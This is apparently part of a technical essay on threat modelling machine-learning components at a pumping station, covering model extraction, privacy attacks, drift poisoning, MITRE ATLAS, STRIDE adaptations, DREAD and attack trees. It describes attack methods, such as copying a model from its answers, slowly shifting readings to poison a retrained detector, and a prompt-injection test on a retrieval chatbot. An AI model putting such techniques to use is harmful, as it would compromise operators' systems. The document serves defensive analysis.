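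In model extraction, an attacker uses a model's answers to build a copy of it. Four suitable queries are enough to copy the simple model above exactly. The log-odds ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) of each answer equal the score *z*, which has four unknown numbers, so the attacker gets four equations and can solve them with school algebra. The attack takes more queries if the service returns only "alert" or "no alert".

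Neural networks are much harder to copy. Vassilev and colleagues cite work showing that exact extraction is impossible and that building even a functionally equivalent copy generally takes too much computation. In practice, attackers settle for an approximate copy. CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* describes a 2020 exercise in which Microsoft's own security testers queried an internal model that allocated cloud resources. They built a working copy, found inputs that the copy handled wrongly, and used those inputs to make the real model approve requests it should have refused.

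At the pumping station, stealing the model file would often be simpler. Extraction matters more when the vendor keeps the model in its cloud and offers it as a service. The vendor can limit the number of queries or look for suspicious ones, but well-resourced attackers can get around both measures.

Attackers can also use queries to learn about the training data. In membership inference, the attacker has a record and tries to determine whether the vendor trained the model on it. In one widely used test, the attacker concludes that the vendor did if the model's error on that record is lower than its average error on the training data, since training reduces the error on the examples it uses. Attackers use property inference to learn a fact about the whole data set, such as the share of pumps that failed within two years, and reconstruction to try to recover the records themselves.

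These attacks are less worrying for a single station than for a hospital. They matter more when a vendor pools data from several utilities, because one customer might learn how often another's equipment breaks down. That information could interest a competitor or someone choosing which station to attack.

The main defence is differential privacy, which adds randomness during training so that no single record affects the result too much. In its basic form, it ensures that adding or removing one record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. A small ε gives strong protection but makes the model less accurate. The 2020 US Census used ε = 19.61, for which e^ε is about 330 million, so this bound alone would guarantee very little. Vassilev and colleagues therefore recommend also testing how much a model leaks in practice, for example by planting recognisable false records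 and looking for traces of them in its output.

One failure at the station accounts for 336 hourly records, and a vendor that wants to hide the failure has to protect all of them together. Differential privacy's basic guarantee weakens from ε to *k*ε for a group of *k* records. It also gives no guarantee against model extraction, and several studies have found that it does not stop property inference.

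### Resource exhaustion

Energy-latency attacks use inputs that make a model consume more time or electricity than usual. The attacker needs only black-box access, and researchers have demonstrated these attacks on neural networks for images and language. The station's prediction model is a poor target if it does the same number of calculations for every set of readings. The assistant is a better target because longer answers take longer to generate, so a document that provokes very long answers could delay every other work order. Simply flooding either model with requests could have the same effect, so limits on requests, output length and running time are worth having anyway.

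### When drift or a broken sensor looks like an attack

An unusual reading may come from an attacker, a faulty sensor or a real change in the plant. Vassilev and colleagues exclude failures that don't involve an attacker from their taxonomy, but a plant's engineers often see the symptoms long before they know the cause.

Suppose the station also has a simple vibration detector, retrained each month, that raises an alarm when a reading is more than three standard deviations above last month's average. The average is 3.0 millimetres per second and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the limit is 4.5. An attacker raises the reported readings by a further 0.3 each month. Because each month's average is close to the last, the share of readings that trigger an alarm rises only from about 0.1% to 0.8%, which a busy operator may not notice. After ten months, the average is 6.0 and the limit is 7.5,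 so a sudden rise to 7 no longer triggers the alarm it would have triggered at the start.

A bearing that wears at the same rate would produce the same data, and so could a sensor that slowly loses its calibration. In all three cases, monthly retraining trains the detector to treat the rise as normal. Retraining less often would make the attack harder, but would also produce more false alarms when the plant changes for ordinary reasons. The operator can reduce this conflict by comparing each month's data with a fixed reference period as well as the previous month. A permanent limit of 7 millimetres per second, like the rule in the previous section, would also eventually catch the rise, because retraining doesn't change it.

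Some evidence helps distinguish an attack from a fault or drift. A technician with a handheld meter can check whether the pump vibrates as much as the historian shows. If the meter and the historian disagree, the problem lies in the sensor or the data path, and comparing the sensor's raw signal with the stored value narrows it down further. A change across many pumps after a cold week is probably drift. An evasion attack moves readings in the direction that suppresses an alert, whereas a fault can move them in any direction. None of this is conclusive, since a fault can happen to suppress an alert and a careful attacker can imitate a fault.

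Sensor faults are presumably far more common than intrusions, so a maintenance team that treats every odd reading as a fault will nearly always be right, but it will never find an attack. A reasonable compromise is to check access logs when a fault has hidden a serious problem, or when a replacement sensor shows that the old one worked properly.

### What attackers have done outside the laboratory

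MITRE ATLAS is the main public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, modelled it on ATT&CK, its catalogue of conventional attacks. ATLAS lists tactics (an attacker's objectives at each stage) and techniques (ways of achieving them). CyberDefenders counts 16 tactics, about 170 techniques including sub-techniques, and 57 case studies in the May 2026 release. EC-Council, a security training organisation, gives the same totals and also counts 35 mitigations. The catalogue had 33 case studies in September 2025, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). MITRE now releases updates monthly, so the current totals may be higher.

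Two of the tactics are specific to AI. "AI Model Access" covers the ways to reach a model, from sending it queries to holding its parameters. "AI Attack Staging" covers preparation, such as training a substitute model or creating a backdoor. Most of the others come from ATT&CK, because an intruder usually has to break into a network before reaching the model. At the pumping station, an attacker might start with a stolen maintenance password and only later move on to poisoning.

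Some of the ATLAS case studies are exercises by a company's own testers, like the Microsoft case, and Vassilev and colleagues point out that several of the malware examples are demonstrations by researchers that led to no attacks in the wild. CyberDefenders therefore slightly overstates when it describes the case studies as real attacks on real systems. MITRE now records how strong the evidence for each technique is. The label "feasible" means that a technique has worked in a research or academic setting. Users can filter the catalogue by this maturity level, according to *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026). Siemens, a large maker of industrial equipment, was among the companies that supported the work.

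Much of what people know about these attacks still comes from research. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) collects 93 threats to machine learning, with 55 from academic papers, 26 from ATLAS and 12 from a database of AI incidents.

Attackers have used both evasion and poisoning in the real world. Users of the identity service ID.me tried to fool its face recognition more than 80,000 times in the second half of 2020, using masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. Spammers sent millions of emails to try to poison Gmail's filter. Attackers also submitted many similar samples of one kind of ransomware to VirusTotal, a shared malware-checking service, to make it misclassify that ransomware. Both poisoning attacks relied on the operator updating the model with new data, as the pumping station's vendor does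 every month.

None of these incidents took place in a plant, and the industrial experiments above used datasets or testbeds. Attacks on plants are common enough for MITRE to track. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the October release of ATT&CK added campaigns against US water utilities. It also added AI-focused techniques to the section on office and cloud systems, while the new techniques for industrial control systems cover executing code and communicating with compromised machines.

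A utility with a limited budget should therefore deal with stolen passwords and exposed controllers first. This also makes poisoning and evasion harder, because both usually require access to the plant's records or sensors. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. If someone poisoned the station's model, staff would see only a pump that failed without warning, and few maintenance teams would check the training data for the cause.

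## How far does STRIDE carry over to learned components?

A maintenance team will find poisoned records before a pump fails only if something prompts it to check the training data. STRIDE can prompt that check because analysts ask a fixed set of questions about each part of a system diagram. But Kohnfelder and Garg wrote it for ordinary software, and none of its six categories is specific to models that learn. Researchers have since adapted it to learned components, some by changing the diagram and others by changing the category definitions or the rest of the procedure.

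### The six categories

Each STRIDE category describes the violation of one security property. The table follows Microsoft's own account of the method, *Threat Modeling* (Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, 2006).

| Threat | Property it violates | What the property means |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | The system has established who its users are |
| Tampering | Integrity | Only appropriate people change data and system resources, and only in appropriate ways |
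| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Users cannot do something and later deny it |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Only the intended people can see the data |
| Denial of service | Availability | Systems are ready when people need them and perform acceptably |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | The system explicitly allows or denies each user access to resources |

The property helps the team choose a defence. If the threat is tampering, they look for ways to protect integrity, such as digital signatures.

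Analysts apply the categories to a data flow diagram. The pumping station's diagram has 4 external entities, 5 processes, 3 data stores and 15 arrows (three of its twelve numbered flows contain two arrows each). Asking about all six threats for all 27 elements would take 162 questions. A variant called STRIDE per element asks only about the threats that Microsoft tended to see for each type of element:

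| Element | Threats to consider | Questions at the station |
|---|---|---|
| External entity | Spoofing, repudiation | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| Process | All six | 5 × 6 = 30 |
| Data store | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| Data flow | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service | 15 × 3 = 45 |

That makes 92 questions. Shostack also applies repudiation to data stores that serve as logs, since an attacker may delete the evidence. The historian serves as a log, so the total is 93.

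The mapping came from an unpublished analysis of known software vulnerabilities. Shostack makes "no claim of universal applicability" for it, because it concentrates on the problems for which Microsoft issues updates, and those problems rarely involve vibration sensors.

STRIDE per interaction reduces the work further by examining only the data flows that cross a trust boundary. Jaal and Bahsi (2025), in *Holistic Cyber Threat Modeling for Machine Learning-Based Systems*, recommend it for large systems but prefer the per-element variant for small and medium ones because it covers more threats. Only 7 of the station's 15 data flows cross a boundary. The flow of readings from the pump to the PLC does not, so an analyst using STRIDE per interaction would skip it, even though someone could change the model's input there by moving a vibration sensor.

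Hernan and colleagues suggest examining data flows inside a trust boundary, but spending less time on them. This is a compromise between a strict theorist, who would ignore anything inside the boundary, and a practitioner, who would say that anything can fail. It is good advice for a plant with old equipment.

### Why the drawing matters so much

In STRIDE per element, how an analyst draws the learned model determines which threats they consider. Jaal and Bahsi show this with a home patient-monitoring system that uses a learned model to support medical decisions. Their review of earlier work found that Cagnazzo and colleagues (2018) had drawn the model as a single external entity. STRIDE per element covers only spoofing and repudiation for external entities, so the method does not prompt the analyst to ask whether someone could alter or steal the model.

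Jaal and Bahsi instead draw the model registry, which holds each version of the model and details such as its training settings, as a data store. They reason that a registry, much like a database, answers requests from other components and does not normally start a connection. They draw four steps of the model's life cycle as processes: data engineering, training, tuning and performance monitoring. They also put a boundary between data engineering and training, because different teams may handle the labelled data and attackers have good reason to target it.

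The whole diagram has 2 external entities, 10 processes, 2 data stores and 25 data flows. The machine-learning part accounts for 4 of the processes, 1 data store and 9 flows. The researchers found 18 threats in that part. Eight exploit the way models learn and 10 are conventional.

Three STRIDE categories apply to the queries that the hospital's central system sends to the model. An attacker can tamper with a query to carry out evasion, eavesdrop on patient data (information disclosure), or flood the model with requests (denial of service). Stolen queries and answers can also help an attacker build a substitute model for evasion. The best argument for covering conventional and model-specific attacks in one analysis is that an attacker may need a conventional attack to carry out a model-specific one.

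However, the diagram shows queries going to the registry and predictions coming back from it, even though a stored model cannot compute anything until a program loads and runs it. Hernan and colleagues warn against this kind of shortcut and advise analysts to make sure that a process always reads and writes the data. The pumping station's diagram shows the model file separately from the prediction service that runs it. Because the service is a process, all six questions apply to it, including whether another program could pose as it and whether a malicious model file could use the service's permissions.

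Jaal and Bahsi asked four experts, whom they knew professionally, to review the results. All four found the diagram sensible and the threats relevant. One wanted separate registries for the deployed model and older versions, and also raised backdoor attacks. Two others suggested adding privilege escalation and insider threats. Their review is a fairly weak test, because confirming that a listed threat is relevant is easier than noticing a missing one, and they had no complete list to check against. Jaal and Bahsi also assume that the hospital trains its own model. The pumping station's vendor trains in the cloud, so the cloud's administrators and other customers are also possible attackers.

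Training data is easy to leave out of a diagram. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), Microsoft's guidance on machine learning, tells teams to include it and to assume that an attacker has compromised both the data and its supplier. It presents this as a new way to view trust boundaries. In *Threat Modeling Thursday* (2020), a post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, Shostack replied that this seems to mean only that teams should track all of their boundaries, including those around training data. He has a point, but the reminder is still useful. At the station, the maintenance team's repair records (flow 12) look like paperwork, so an analyst might leave them out and then have nowhere on the diagram to record an attack that flips the labels.

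Sensors cause a different problem because they don't clearly match any of the standard shapes. *Introducing the Cyber-Physical Data Flow Diagram to Improve Threat Modelling* (Liebl, Ferguson and colleagues, 2026) argues that people can reasonably draw a sensor as a process, a data store, an external entity or a combination, and that those who are unsure may leave it out. It proposes a new element, the "physical link", for sensors and actuators. An experiment with 26 students, who analysed a wearable voice assistant and health monitor, suggests that the extended notation helps people find more attacks. The station's diagram treats the pump, its sensors and its motor as one external entity, so it has the weakness the paper describes.

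### STRIDE-AI (2021): starting from failures

*STRIDE-AI* (Mauri and Damiani, 2021) starts from the ways each asset can fail. It deals mostly with data, and an extended version, *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE* (2022), adds models and artefacts.

The method lists assets in six groups: data, models, actors, processes, tools and artefacts. Artefacts include the model's architecture and any hardware design made for it. The 2022 paper works out failures for data, models and artefacts, but leaves actors, processes and tools to the reader.

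Mauri and Damiani use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to identify how each asset can fail. The method began in the military and spread to aerospace and manufacturing. The people responsible for an asset list its functions. Others note what each function depends on and identify defects that could impair it, with their causes and effects. The paper supplies questions such as "What must the asset not do?" and "What has gone wrong with this asset in the past?"

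The station's vendor retrains on labelled examples that teach the next model which readings come before a failure, and these examples depend on accurate repair records. One failure mode is that a past breakdown is missing, perhaps because an intruder deleted it. Another is that a timely repair can prevent a breakdown, so the readings before it are misleadingly labelled "healthy". STRIDE per element could easily miss the second failure mode because it involves no attack and each element works as designed. FMEA is more likely to find it because analysts start from the failure and then look for the cause.

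**Match failures to properties and threats.** Mauri and Damiani redefine the six properties for machine learning:

- Authenticity (their term for authentication): an output verifiably came from the model.
- Integrity: unauthorised parties cannot change or add to the information that the model uses or generates at any stage of its life.
- Non-repudiation: nobody can deny that the model produced a particular output.
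- Confidentiality: using the model reveals nothing except its input and output.
- Availability: the model's outputs are useful and "clearly distinguishable from random noise".
- Authorisation: only authorised parties can submit inputs and receive the results.

The definition of availability changes the most. In ordinary STRIDE, a prediction service is available if it answers on time, but under the new definition it is unavailable if poisoning has made its answers useless. The analyst therefore records the poisoning as denial of service.

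Mauri and Damiani also give a more exact definition of confidentiality for training data. Let *f* be the training set, *e* one of its records and *r* a random record. The set is confidential if someone who observes the model trained on *f* can learn no more about *e* than from a model trained on

*f* − {*e*} + {*r*},

which is the same set with *e* replaced by *r*. This resembles differential privacy but has no ε to allow for a small leak, so it is a very strict standard. A nearest-neighbour model, which answers by looking up the most similar training example, fails it completely because it contains its own training set.

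The papers provide tables that link each asset to properties, threats and known attacks. These tables save time, but analysts still need to use their own judgement. For example, the entry for raw data omits integrity, even though it lists stealthy modification of raw data as an attack. Mauri and Damiani do assign integrity to the raw data stream in their own case study. The 2022 table lists all six threats for deployed models, which is safe but gives an analyst little idea of where to start.

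Mauri and Damiani score threats with DREAD, which Microsoft added to its threat modelling around 2002, according to slides by Shostack (2008). Analysts rate each threat from 1 to 10 on damage potential, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability, then average the ratings.

The step of **choosing controls** is largely missing. The 2021 paper says in its introduction that the method can guide this choice, but its conclusion puts the choice outside its scope. The 2022 paper leaves it to future research. Both papers suggest distributed ledgers, which are shared records that are hard to alter. A ledger could stop an intruder from deleting the record of a breakdown, but it would also preserve a false repair record.

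### The solar power case

Mauri and Damiani tried the method on a system from TOREADOR, an EU research project. Light-source, a large European renewable energy company, wanted to predict hardware failures at its solar power plants. Sensors send readings to a data logger, which signs them. Light-source's platform then removes identifying details, adds labels to the training data and streams it to the TOREADOR platform, which trains the model. Staff see the model's predictions on a dashboard and use them to plan maintenance. The design is similar to the pumping station's, which makes this case more relevant here than the hospital one.

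The training data stream is one of two assets the analysis covers in detail. An attacker could tamper with it by injecting records that never came from Light-source or by flipping the labels on real ones. The analyst can delete the first branch of this threat because the loggers sign their readings. The second remains because Light-source adds the labels after the loggers have signed. The pumping station has the same gap, since even if the utility made the PLC sign every reading, anyone with a technician's password could still change the repair records that supply the labels.

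One tampering threat to the trained model is that someone with remote access switches its computation from a GPU to a CPU. This doubles the delay, so predictions arrive out of date. Many analysts would call this denial of service instead.

The DREAD scores were as follows:

| Threat | Damage | Reproducibility | Exploitability | Affected users | Discoverability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
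| Spoofing, training data | 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 4.0 |
| Tampering, training data | 7 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 4.4 |
| Tampering, trained model | 6 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5.2 |

All three count as medium risk, but their ranking is fragile. If a colleague scored the damage from tampering with the training data as 5 instead of 7, the first two threats would tie. Shostack criticises DREAD for adding numbers without defining their scales, which can make a judgement look like a calculation. Mauri and Damiani accept that the ratings are subjective and use DREAD only for a quick first assessment.

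Averaging the scores is a further problem for a plant. A threat that scores 10 for damage and 3 for everything else also averages 4.4, even if the damage is a burst water main. As a partial solution, Mauri and Damiani use the severity score from the failure analysis as a minimum for the DREAD result. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* goes further and lets impact alone determine priority, while likelihood influences only the type of response.

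Jaal and Bahsi raise two objections to STRIDE-AI (2021). The first is that its data flow diagram uses non-standard notation and it is unclear how the threats follow from the diagram. The second is that FMEA is complex for IT and security staff who do not know safety engineering. The first objection is serious, because a second analyst would struggle to repeat the work or check that nothing was missing. The second is weaker in a factory than in a hospital's IT department, because manufacturing engineers have used FMEA for decades. At some plants, the security analyst may be the only person who has to learn it.

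### STRIDE-AI (2026): a new reading of the categories

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026), in *STRIDE-AI*, present an unrelated method with the same name. They keep the six categories but give each a new meaning for AI:

| STRIDE category | Meaning in STRIDE-AI (2026) |
|---|---|
| Spoofing | Impersonating a trusted model |
| Tampering | Poisoning data or a model |
| Repudiation | Losing track of where an output came from |
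| Information disclosure | Recovering training data by querying the model |
| Denial of service | Exhausting computing resources |
| Elevation of privilege | Bypassing the model's safety training |

The method places this list within a six-phase assessment that starts with defining the scope and ends with penetration testing and a report. It multiplies likelihood by impact, each scored from 1 to 5, and treats a result of 20 or more as critical.

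Its validation consists of one test on a chatbot in a sandbox. The chatbot used Llama-3-8b, a small language model, to answer questions about a fictional company. The researchers wrote 50 hostile prompts in five groups of ten and ran each prompt three times. Attacks succeeded 80% of the time at first, and 15% of the time after the researchers cleaned the retrieved documents and marked them as separate from the chatbot's instructions.

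These figures measure two defences against prompt injection. They give little evidence on whether the six categories help analysts find threats, because the paper does not compare using the categories with using ordinary STRIDE, another method or unaided experts. The analysis identified prompt injection through retrieved documents as a critical risk, but the paper cites earlier work on that attack, so an informed analyst would probably have looked for it anyway. The rates also appear to be rounded, since each group had 30 trials and 15% of 30 is 4.5.

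Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz acknowledge that they relied on a single case and that different analysts may give different risk scores. They designed the method mainly for language models, so it may suit the station's assistant but is of little use for the failure-prediction model.

### STRIDE on the station's retraining loop

The table below applies ordinary STRIDE to the station's retraining loop. Each category has one conventional threat and one that exploits the model. The last column gives a judgement of how well the model-specific threat fits its category.

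| Category | Conventional threat | Model-specific threat | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | An intruder files repair records with a technician's stolen password | Someone poses as the historian and sends the training job a poisoned export | Good |
| Tampering | An intruder replaces the model file on the site network | An intruder deletes two of the six recorded failures, and the next model learns from the other four | Good |
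| Repudiation | Someone deletes the log that shows who changed a repair record | After a missed failure, nobody can show which records trained the model, so the vendor denies responsibility | Partial: poor record-keeping is enough |
| Information disclosure | Someone copies the monthly export on its way to the cloud | Another of the vendor's customers uses a shared model's answers to infer how often the station's pumps fail | Partial: each query is permitted |
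| Denial of service | An intruder blocks the export, so the model goes out of date | Poisoned records cause so many false alerts that the team ignores the model | Forced: the service still runs normally |
| Elevation of privilege | A maintenance account gains administrator rights on the historian | An operator slows a failing pump whenever the prediction service takes its hourly readings, so no alert appears | Forced: the operator needs no new rights |

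The conventional column is easy to fill in, as are the model-specific entries for spoofing and tampering, where the attacker breaks a familiar rule to reach the training data. STRIDE fits less well when the attacker breaks no access rule and the harm comes from how the model responds. The false-alert threat, however, fits the wider definition of availability in STRIDE-AI (2021).

### Evasion has no settled place

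The slowed pump is the hardest case in the table. The sensors report the true vibration at that moment, nobody alters a reading, and the operator is allowed to change the speed. The attack manipulates real conditions so that accurate data misleads the model. It is listed under elevation of privilege only because Marshall and colleagues classify targeted evasion there, on the grounds that the attacker "is now in control of your model". They also say that these attacks do not necessarily result in an elevation of privilege.

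Other researchers classify evasion differently. Jaal and Bahsi list it as tampering with the query. Mauri and Damiani include it among the attacks on deployed models, for which they list all six threats. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz recommend a tool for testing evasion, but none of their six redefined categories clearly covers it. Marshall and colleagues also count an attack that causes random errors as denial of service, so even within one document the category depends on the attacker's goal.

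Shostack's 2020 post defends the traditional view using the example of an attacker who adds noise to an X-ray image so that a model misreads it. Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues (2019), whose list of attacks Marshall and colleagues use, state that this requires no special privileges. Shostack draws the system and points out that the attacker still needs permission to write the altered image back to the hospital's image store, which makes the attack ordinary tampering. His argument works for most attacks on the station's data, and arguably for a moved sensor too, since Hernan and colleagues' definition of integrity covers system resources as well as data. It does not work for the slowed pump, because the attacker never has to put anything back.

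Hernan and colleagues advise analysts not to worry too much about terminology. They note that one threat could count as denial of service, but they call it tampering and move on. This is sensible while a team is still looking for threats, but the label matters more when the team chooses a defence. A team that files the slowed pump under tampering will think of digital signatures, but the signatures on these readings would all be valid. If the team files it under elevation of privilege instead, it will think of access controls, which the operator already satisfies. It would be better to take readings at unpredictable times or compare them with the pump's speed over the whole hour.

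Model extraction is also hard to place in STRIDE. Marshall and colleagues describe it first as a kind of read-only tampering and then as information disclosure, followed by a question mark. They treat membership inference as a privacy issue, not a security one. Under that classification, the station would assign membership inference to a privacy team it probably doesn't have.

### Six categories or more?

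One response to these problems is to keep the six categories and give analysts better examples. Jaal and Bahsi do this. In *SecMLOps*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) do it too, including a STRIDE analysis in a security framework for the whole machine-learning life cycle and trying the framework on a pedestrian detection system. *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System* (2025) takes the same approach to language models. This lets a team that already knows STRIDE cover stolen passwords and poisoned records in the same meeting.

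The alternative is to add categories to STRIDE or write a separate list of threats. *Taxonomy of Risks on Automated Fact-Checking Systems Considering its Propagation* (2026) argues that STRIDE has difficulty identifying machine learning risks because the technology came into practical use so recently. Microsoft writes that AI creates attack surfaces that "do not map cleanly to classic threat models". Its 2019 guidance lists eleven threats to machine learning. ASTRIDE, an extension of STRIDE for AI agents, adds a seventh category.

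In 2020, Shostack described the choice as open and was exploring whether the new attacks could be subsets of STRIDE. He has since settled on a combination. His white paper *Why PHANTOM-B?* introduces a separate memory aid for threats to language models, because large catalogues such as MITRE ATLAS are too slow for a team with a deadline. It applies STRIDE to the whole system and PHANTOM-B only to the parts that involve the language model. It also says that ordinary data flow diagrams can show these parts without extension. This does not contradict Liebl and colleagues, whose new symbols are for sensors, actuators and hardware.

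The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Jaal and Bahsi kept the six categories and used them with the diagram to decide where to look, but they also used an earlier edition of NIST's attack taxonomy and Marshall and colleagues' list to identify the model-specific threats. Shostack similarly remarked that he would not expect analysts using STRIDE to discover evasion attacks without special training. An extra category would not help such analysts much either, unless it came with examples.

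An experiment could test this by having two groups of analysts study the same plant, one with the six categories and a page of examples, the other with an extra category for learned components. The researchers would then compare the threats each group found and missed. Until someone runs such a test, the station has good reason to keep the six categories, because the attacks it is most likely to face are conventional and its engineers have little time to learn a new scheme. They should add examples for the training data, the model file and the prediction service. They should also ask whether someone could mislead the model with true readings, a question that STRIDE lacks.

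## Can attack trees describe attacks on a model?

STRIDE gives the station's engineers a list of threats, but an attack usually takes several steps in a particular order. *Enhancing Cybersecurity Through Comprehensive Investigation of Data Flow-Based Attack Scenarios* (Abbaspour Asadollah, Imtiaz and colleagues, 2024) describes the missing sequences as a gap in STRIDE and extends the method to cover them. Attack trees are an older way to fill the same gap. An engineer can also use one to calculate how much a defence would help, provided that the numbers are reasonable and the tree includes any dependencies between steps.

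### Goals, steps and two kinds of node

In Schneier's attack trees, the root at the top is the attacker's goal. Analysts break the goal into subgoals until they reach the leaves, which are steps simple enough to estimate directly. In Schneier's example, a thief who wants to open a safe can pick the lock, cut the safe open or learn the combination. Any one of these is enough, so they meet at an OR node. To learn the combination by eavesdropping, the thief has to listen to the owner and get the owner to say it. Both steps must succeed, so they meet at an AND node.

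Once every leaf has a value, the analyst works upwards to the root:

| Node | Probability of success, if the steps are independent | Minimum cost to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| AND | *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *pₙ* | Sum of the steps' costs |
| OR | 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *pₙ*) | Cost of the cheapest option |

The OR rule works out the chance that every option fails and subtracts it from 1.

The method does not guarantee that the tree is complete. Schneier recommends giving it to someone else, who adds whatever the first analyst missed, and repeating this over several months if necessary. For a learned component, MITRE ATLAS is a ready source of leaf steps. *Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes (with Appendix)* (2025) mentions an attack tree for the SCADA system of a tank and pump facility, which is similar to the pumping station.

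### A worked example: the missed pump

Suppose the attacker wants the station's model to miss a failing pump. The tree below shows three ways to cause this, with invented probabilities.

| Option | Steps that must all succeed | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Get write access to the repair records (0.10); get false records past the data checks (0.4); have the vendor use them in retraining (0.9) | 0.036 |
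| False live readings | Get control of the sensor data (0.05); find values that suppress the alert (0.6) | 0.030 |
| Replaced model file | Get write access to the file (0.08); get the prediction service to load a malicious version (0.5) | 0.040 |

The probability at the root is

1 − (0.964 × 0.970 × 0.960) ≈ 0.102.

This is the chance of success for an attacker who tries all three options. An attacker who tries only the most promising one has a chance of 0.040. Schneier treats the likelihood that an attacker will try as a separate value, so neither figure is the chance that the station will be attacked this year.

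Suppose the vendor signs each model file and the prediction service checks the signature before loading it. If this cuts the last step from 0.5 to 0.05, the third option falls to 0.004 and the root to about 0.069, which reduces the risk in the tree by about a third.

The same defence can look different when judged by the attacker's costs. Suppose poisoning would cost the attacker $23,000, false readings $40,000 and a replaced file $18,000. Suppose also that signing adds $50,000 to the cost of replacing the file, because the attacker now has to steal the vendor's signing key. Poisoning then becomes the cheapest attack, and the defence has raised the attacker's minimum cost by only $5,000. An attacker who can choose freely will choose a route that avoids a single strong defence, which is a good reason to calculate both values.

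The result also depends on who is attacking. A technician already has write access to the repair records, so the first step of poisoning has a probability of 1, and the probability of the whole option rises to 0.36. The root probability becomes about 0.40, and signing the model file only reduces it to 0.38. For this reason, Schneier recommends pairing the tree with knowledge of particular attackers. The station needs at least one calculation for outsiders and another for staff.

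All of these probabilities are guesses, so giving the result to three decimal places would overstate its precision. Halving the three access probabilities would lower the root probability to about 0.05, and doubling them would raise it to about 0.20. In both cases signing would still remove about a third of the risk, so comparisons between designs can be more reliable than the totals. But a small change in the inputs can alter the ranking of the options. Poisoning overtakes the replaced file if the chance of getting write access to the records is 0.12 instead of 0.10. *QuADTool* (2024) presents a tool for attack-defence trees, which include defences as nodes, and its analysis accounts for inaccurate inputs.

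### When two steps share a foothold

The calculation above treats the three options as independent. Suppose instead that poisoning and false readings both start from one foothold, such as a maintenance account that reaches both the historian and the SCADA server, and that the attacker gets this account with probability 0.10. From there, poisoning succeeds with probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 and false readings with probability 0.6. The chance that at least one of them works is

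0.10 × [1 − (0.64 × 0.40)] ≈ 0.074.

An analyst who overlooked the shared account would calculate 0.036 and 0.060 separately and combine them into 0.094. That is too high because it gives the attacker two independent chances to obtain a single password.

At an AND node, the same mistake usually makes the system look safer than it is. Suppose the vendor compares the repair records with a second copy, so the attacker has to alter both, and the chance of getting into each is 0.10. Multiplying these gives a 0.01 chance of getting into both, but if the same password opens both copies, the true chance is 0.10.

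*Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga, 2022) explains that working upwards from the leaves is reliable when each node has only one parent, but not generally reliable when branches share a step. The paper provides an algorithm that handles shared steps for many kinds of value, but it can become very slow on large trees. The paper also proves that even finding a smallest successful attack is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known. The station's tree is small enough to analyse by hand. The analyst calculates the result once with the foothold and once without it, then averages the two results, weighted by the probability of each case.

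They also show that the simple upward calculation still works with shared steps if combining a value with itself leaves it unchanged. Maximum and minimum have this property. For example, the skill an attack requires is the skill its hardest step requires, however many times that step appears.

### Scores borrowed from known software flaws

Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, use maximum and minimum in attack-defence trees for a medical assistant built on a language model. They avoid guessing probabilities by borrowing from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a public scheme for rating software flaws. For each leaf they find a published flaw that resembles the step and take its exploitability score:

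*E* = 8.22 × *AV* × *AC* × *PR* × *UI*

The four factors are how close the attacker must be, how complex the attack is, what privileges it needs and whether a legitimate user must act. An OR node takes the highest score among its children, and an AND node takes the lowest. Nagaraja and Bahsi add the harm only at the root, so a stolen session has the same exploitability whether the attacker wants to change a treatment or read a patient's record.

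The trees divide each attack into preconditions, such as control of the channel that carries prompts, and execution, such as the prompt injection itself. In the main example, both stages and the path as a whole score 3.89. Making all five preconditions harder to meet reduces the path's score to 1.62, while guardrails on the prompts alone reduce it to 2.22. Adding guardrails and human approval on top of the harder preconditions gives no further reduction, because the preconditions are still the harder stage and set the path's score. This helps a team avoid duplicating protection, although the team may still want human approval for other reasons.

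The method lets two analysts look up the same scores, but it loses a lot of information. An attack with ten equally difficult steps scores the same as an attack with one such step. Many different attacks on the medical assistant also score about 7.5 out of 10 overall. Nagaraja and Bahsi acknowledge this and put more weight on how much a defence changes the score.

A rule for carrying difficulty forward is harder to defend. Nagaraja and Bahsi treat the execution step as complex if at least half of the preconditions are complex to achieve. In one of their illustrations, the attacker has two alternative ways in, and strengthening one lowers the score for the next step even though the attacker can still use the other. They call the treatment of ties "conservative", but it makes the system look safer.

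### Trees for four kinds of violation

In *Threat Modeling AI/ML With the Attack Tree*, Hoseini, Suutala and colleagues (2024) apply attack trees to machine learning in general. They organise threats by whether the attacker violates the system's confidentiality, integrity, availability or privacy. They start with the system's architecture and its assets in different operating environments, then use trees to examine the possible attacks. They also evaluate the risk at each node, which they regard as one of the most important steps in determining the overall risk of an attack. They support the analysis with a review of academic papers that summarises threats, attacks and root causes.

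Organising the work by violation avoids some arguments about where evasion belongs in STRIDE. The missed pump is an integrity violation whether the attacker alters a reading or slows the pump at the right moment. Poisoned records that cause hundreds of false alerts would go under availability. The leaf "get write access to the repair records" would appear in both the integrity and availability trees, and a defence there would count in both.

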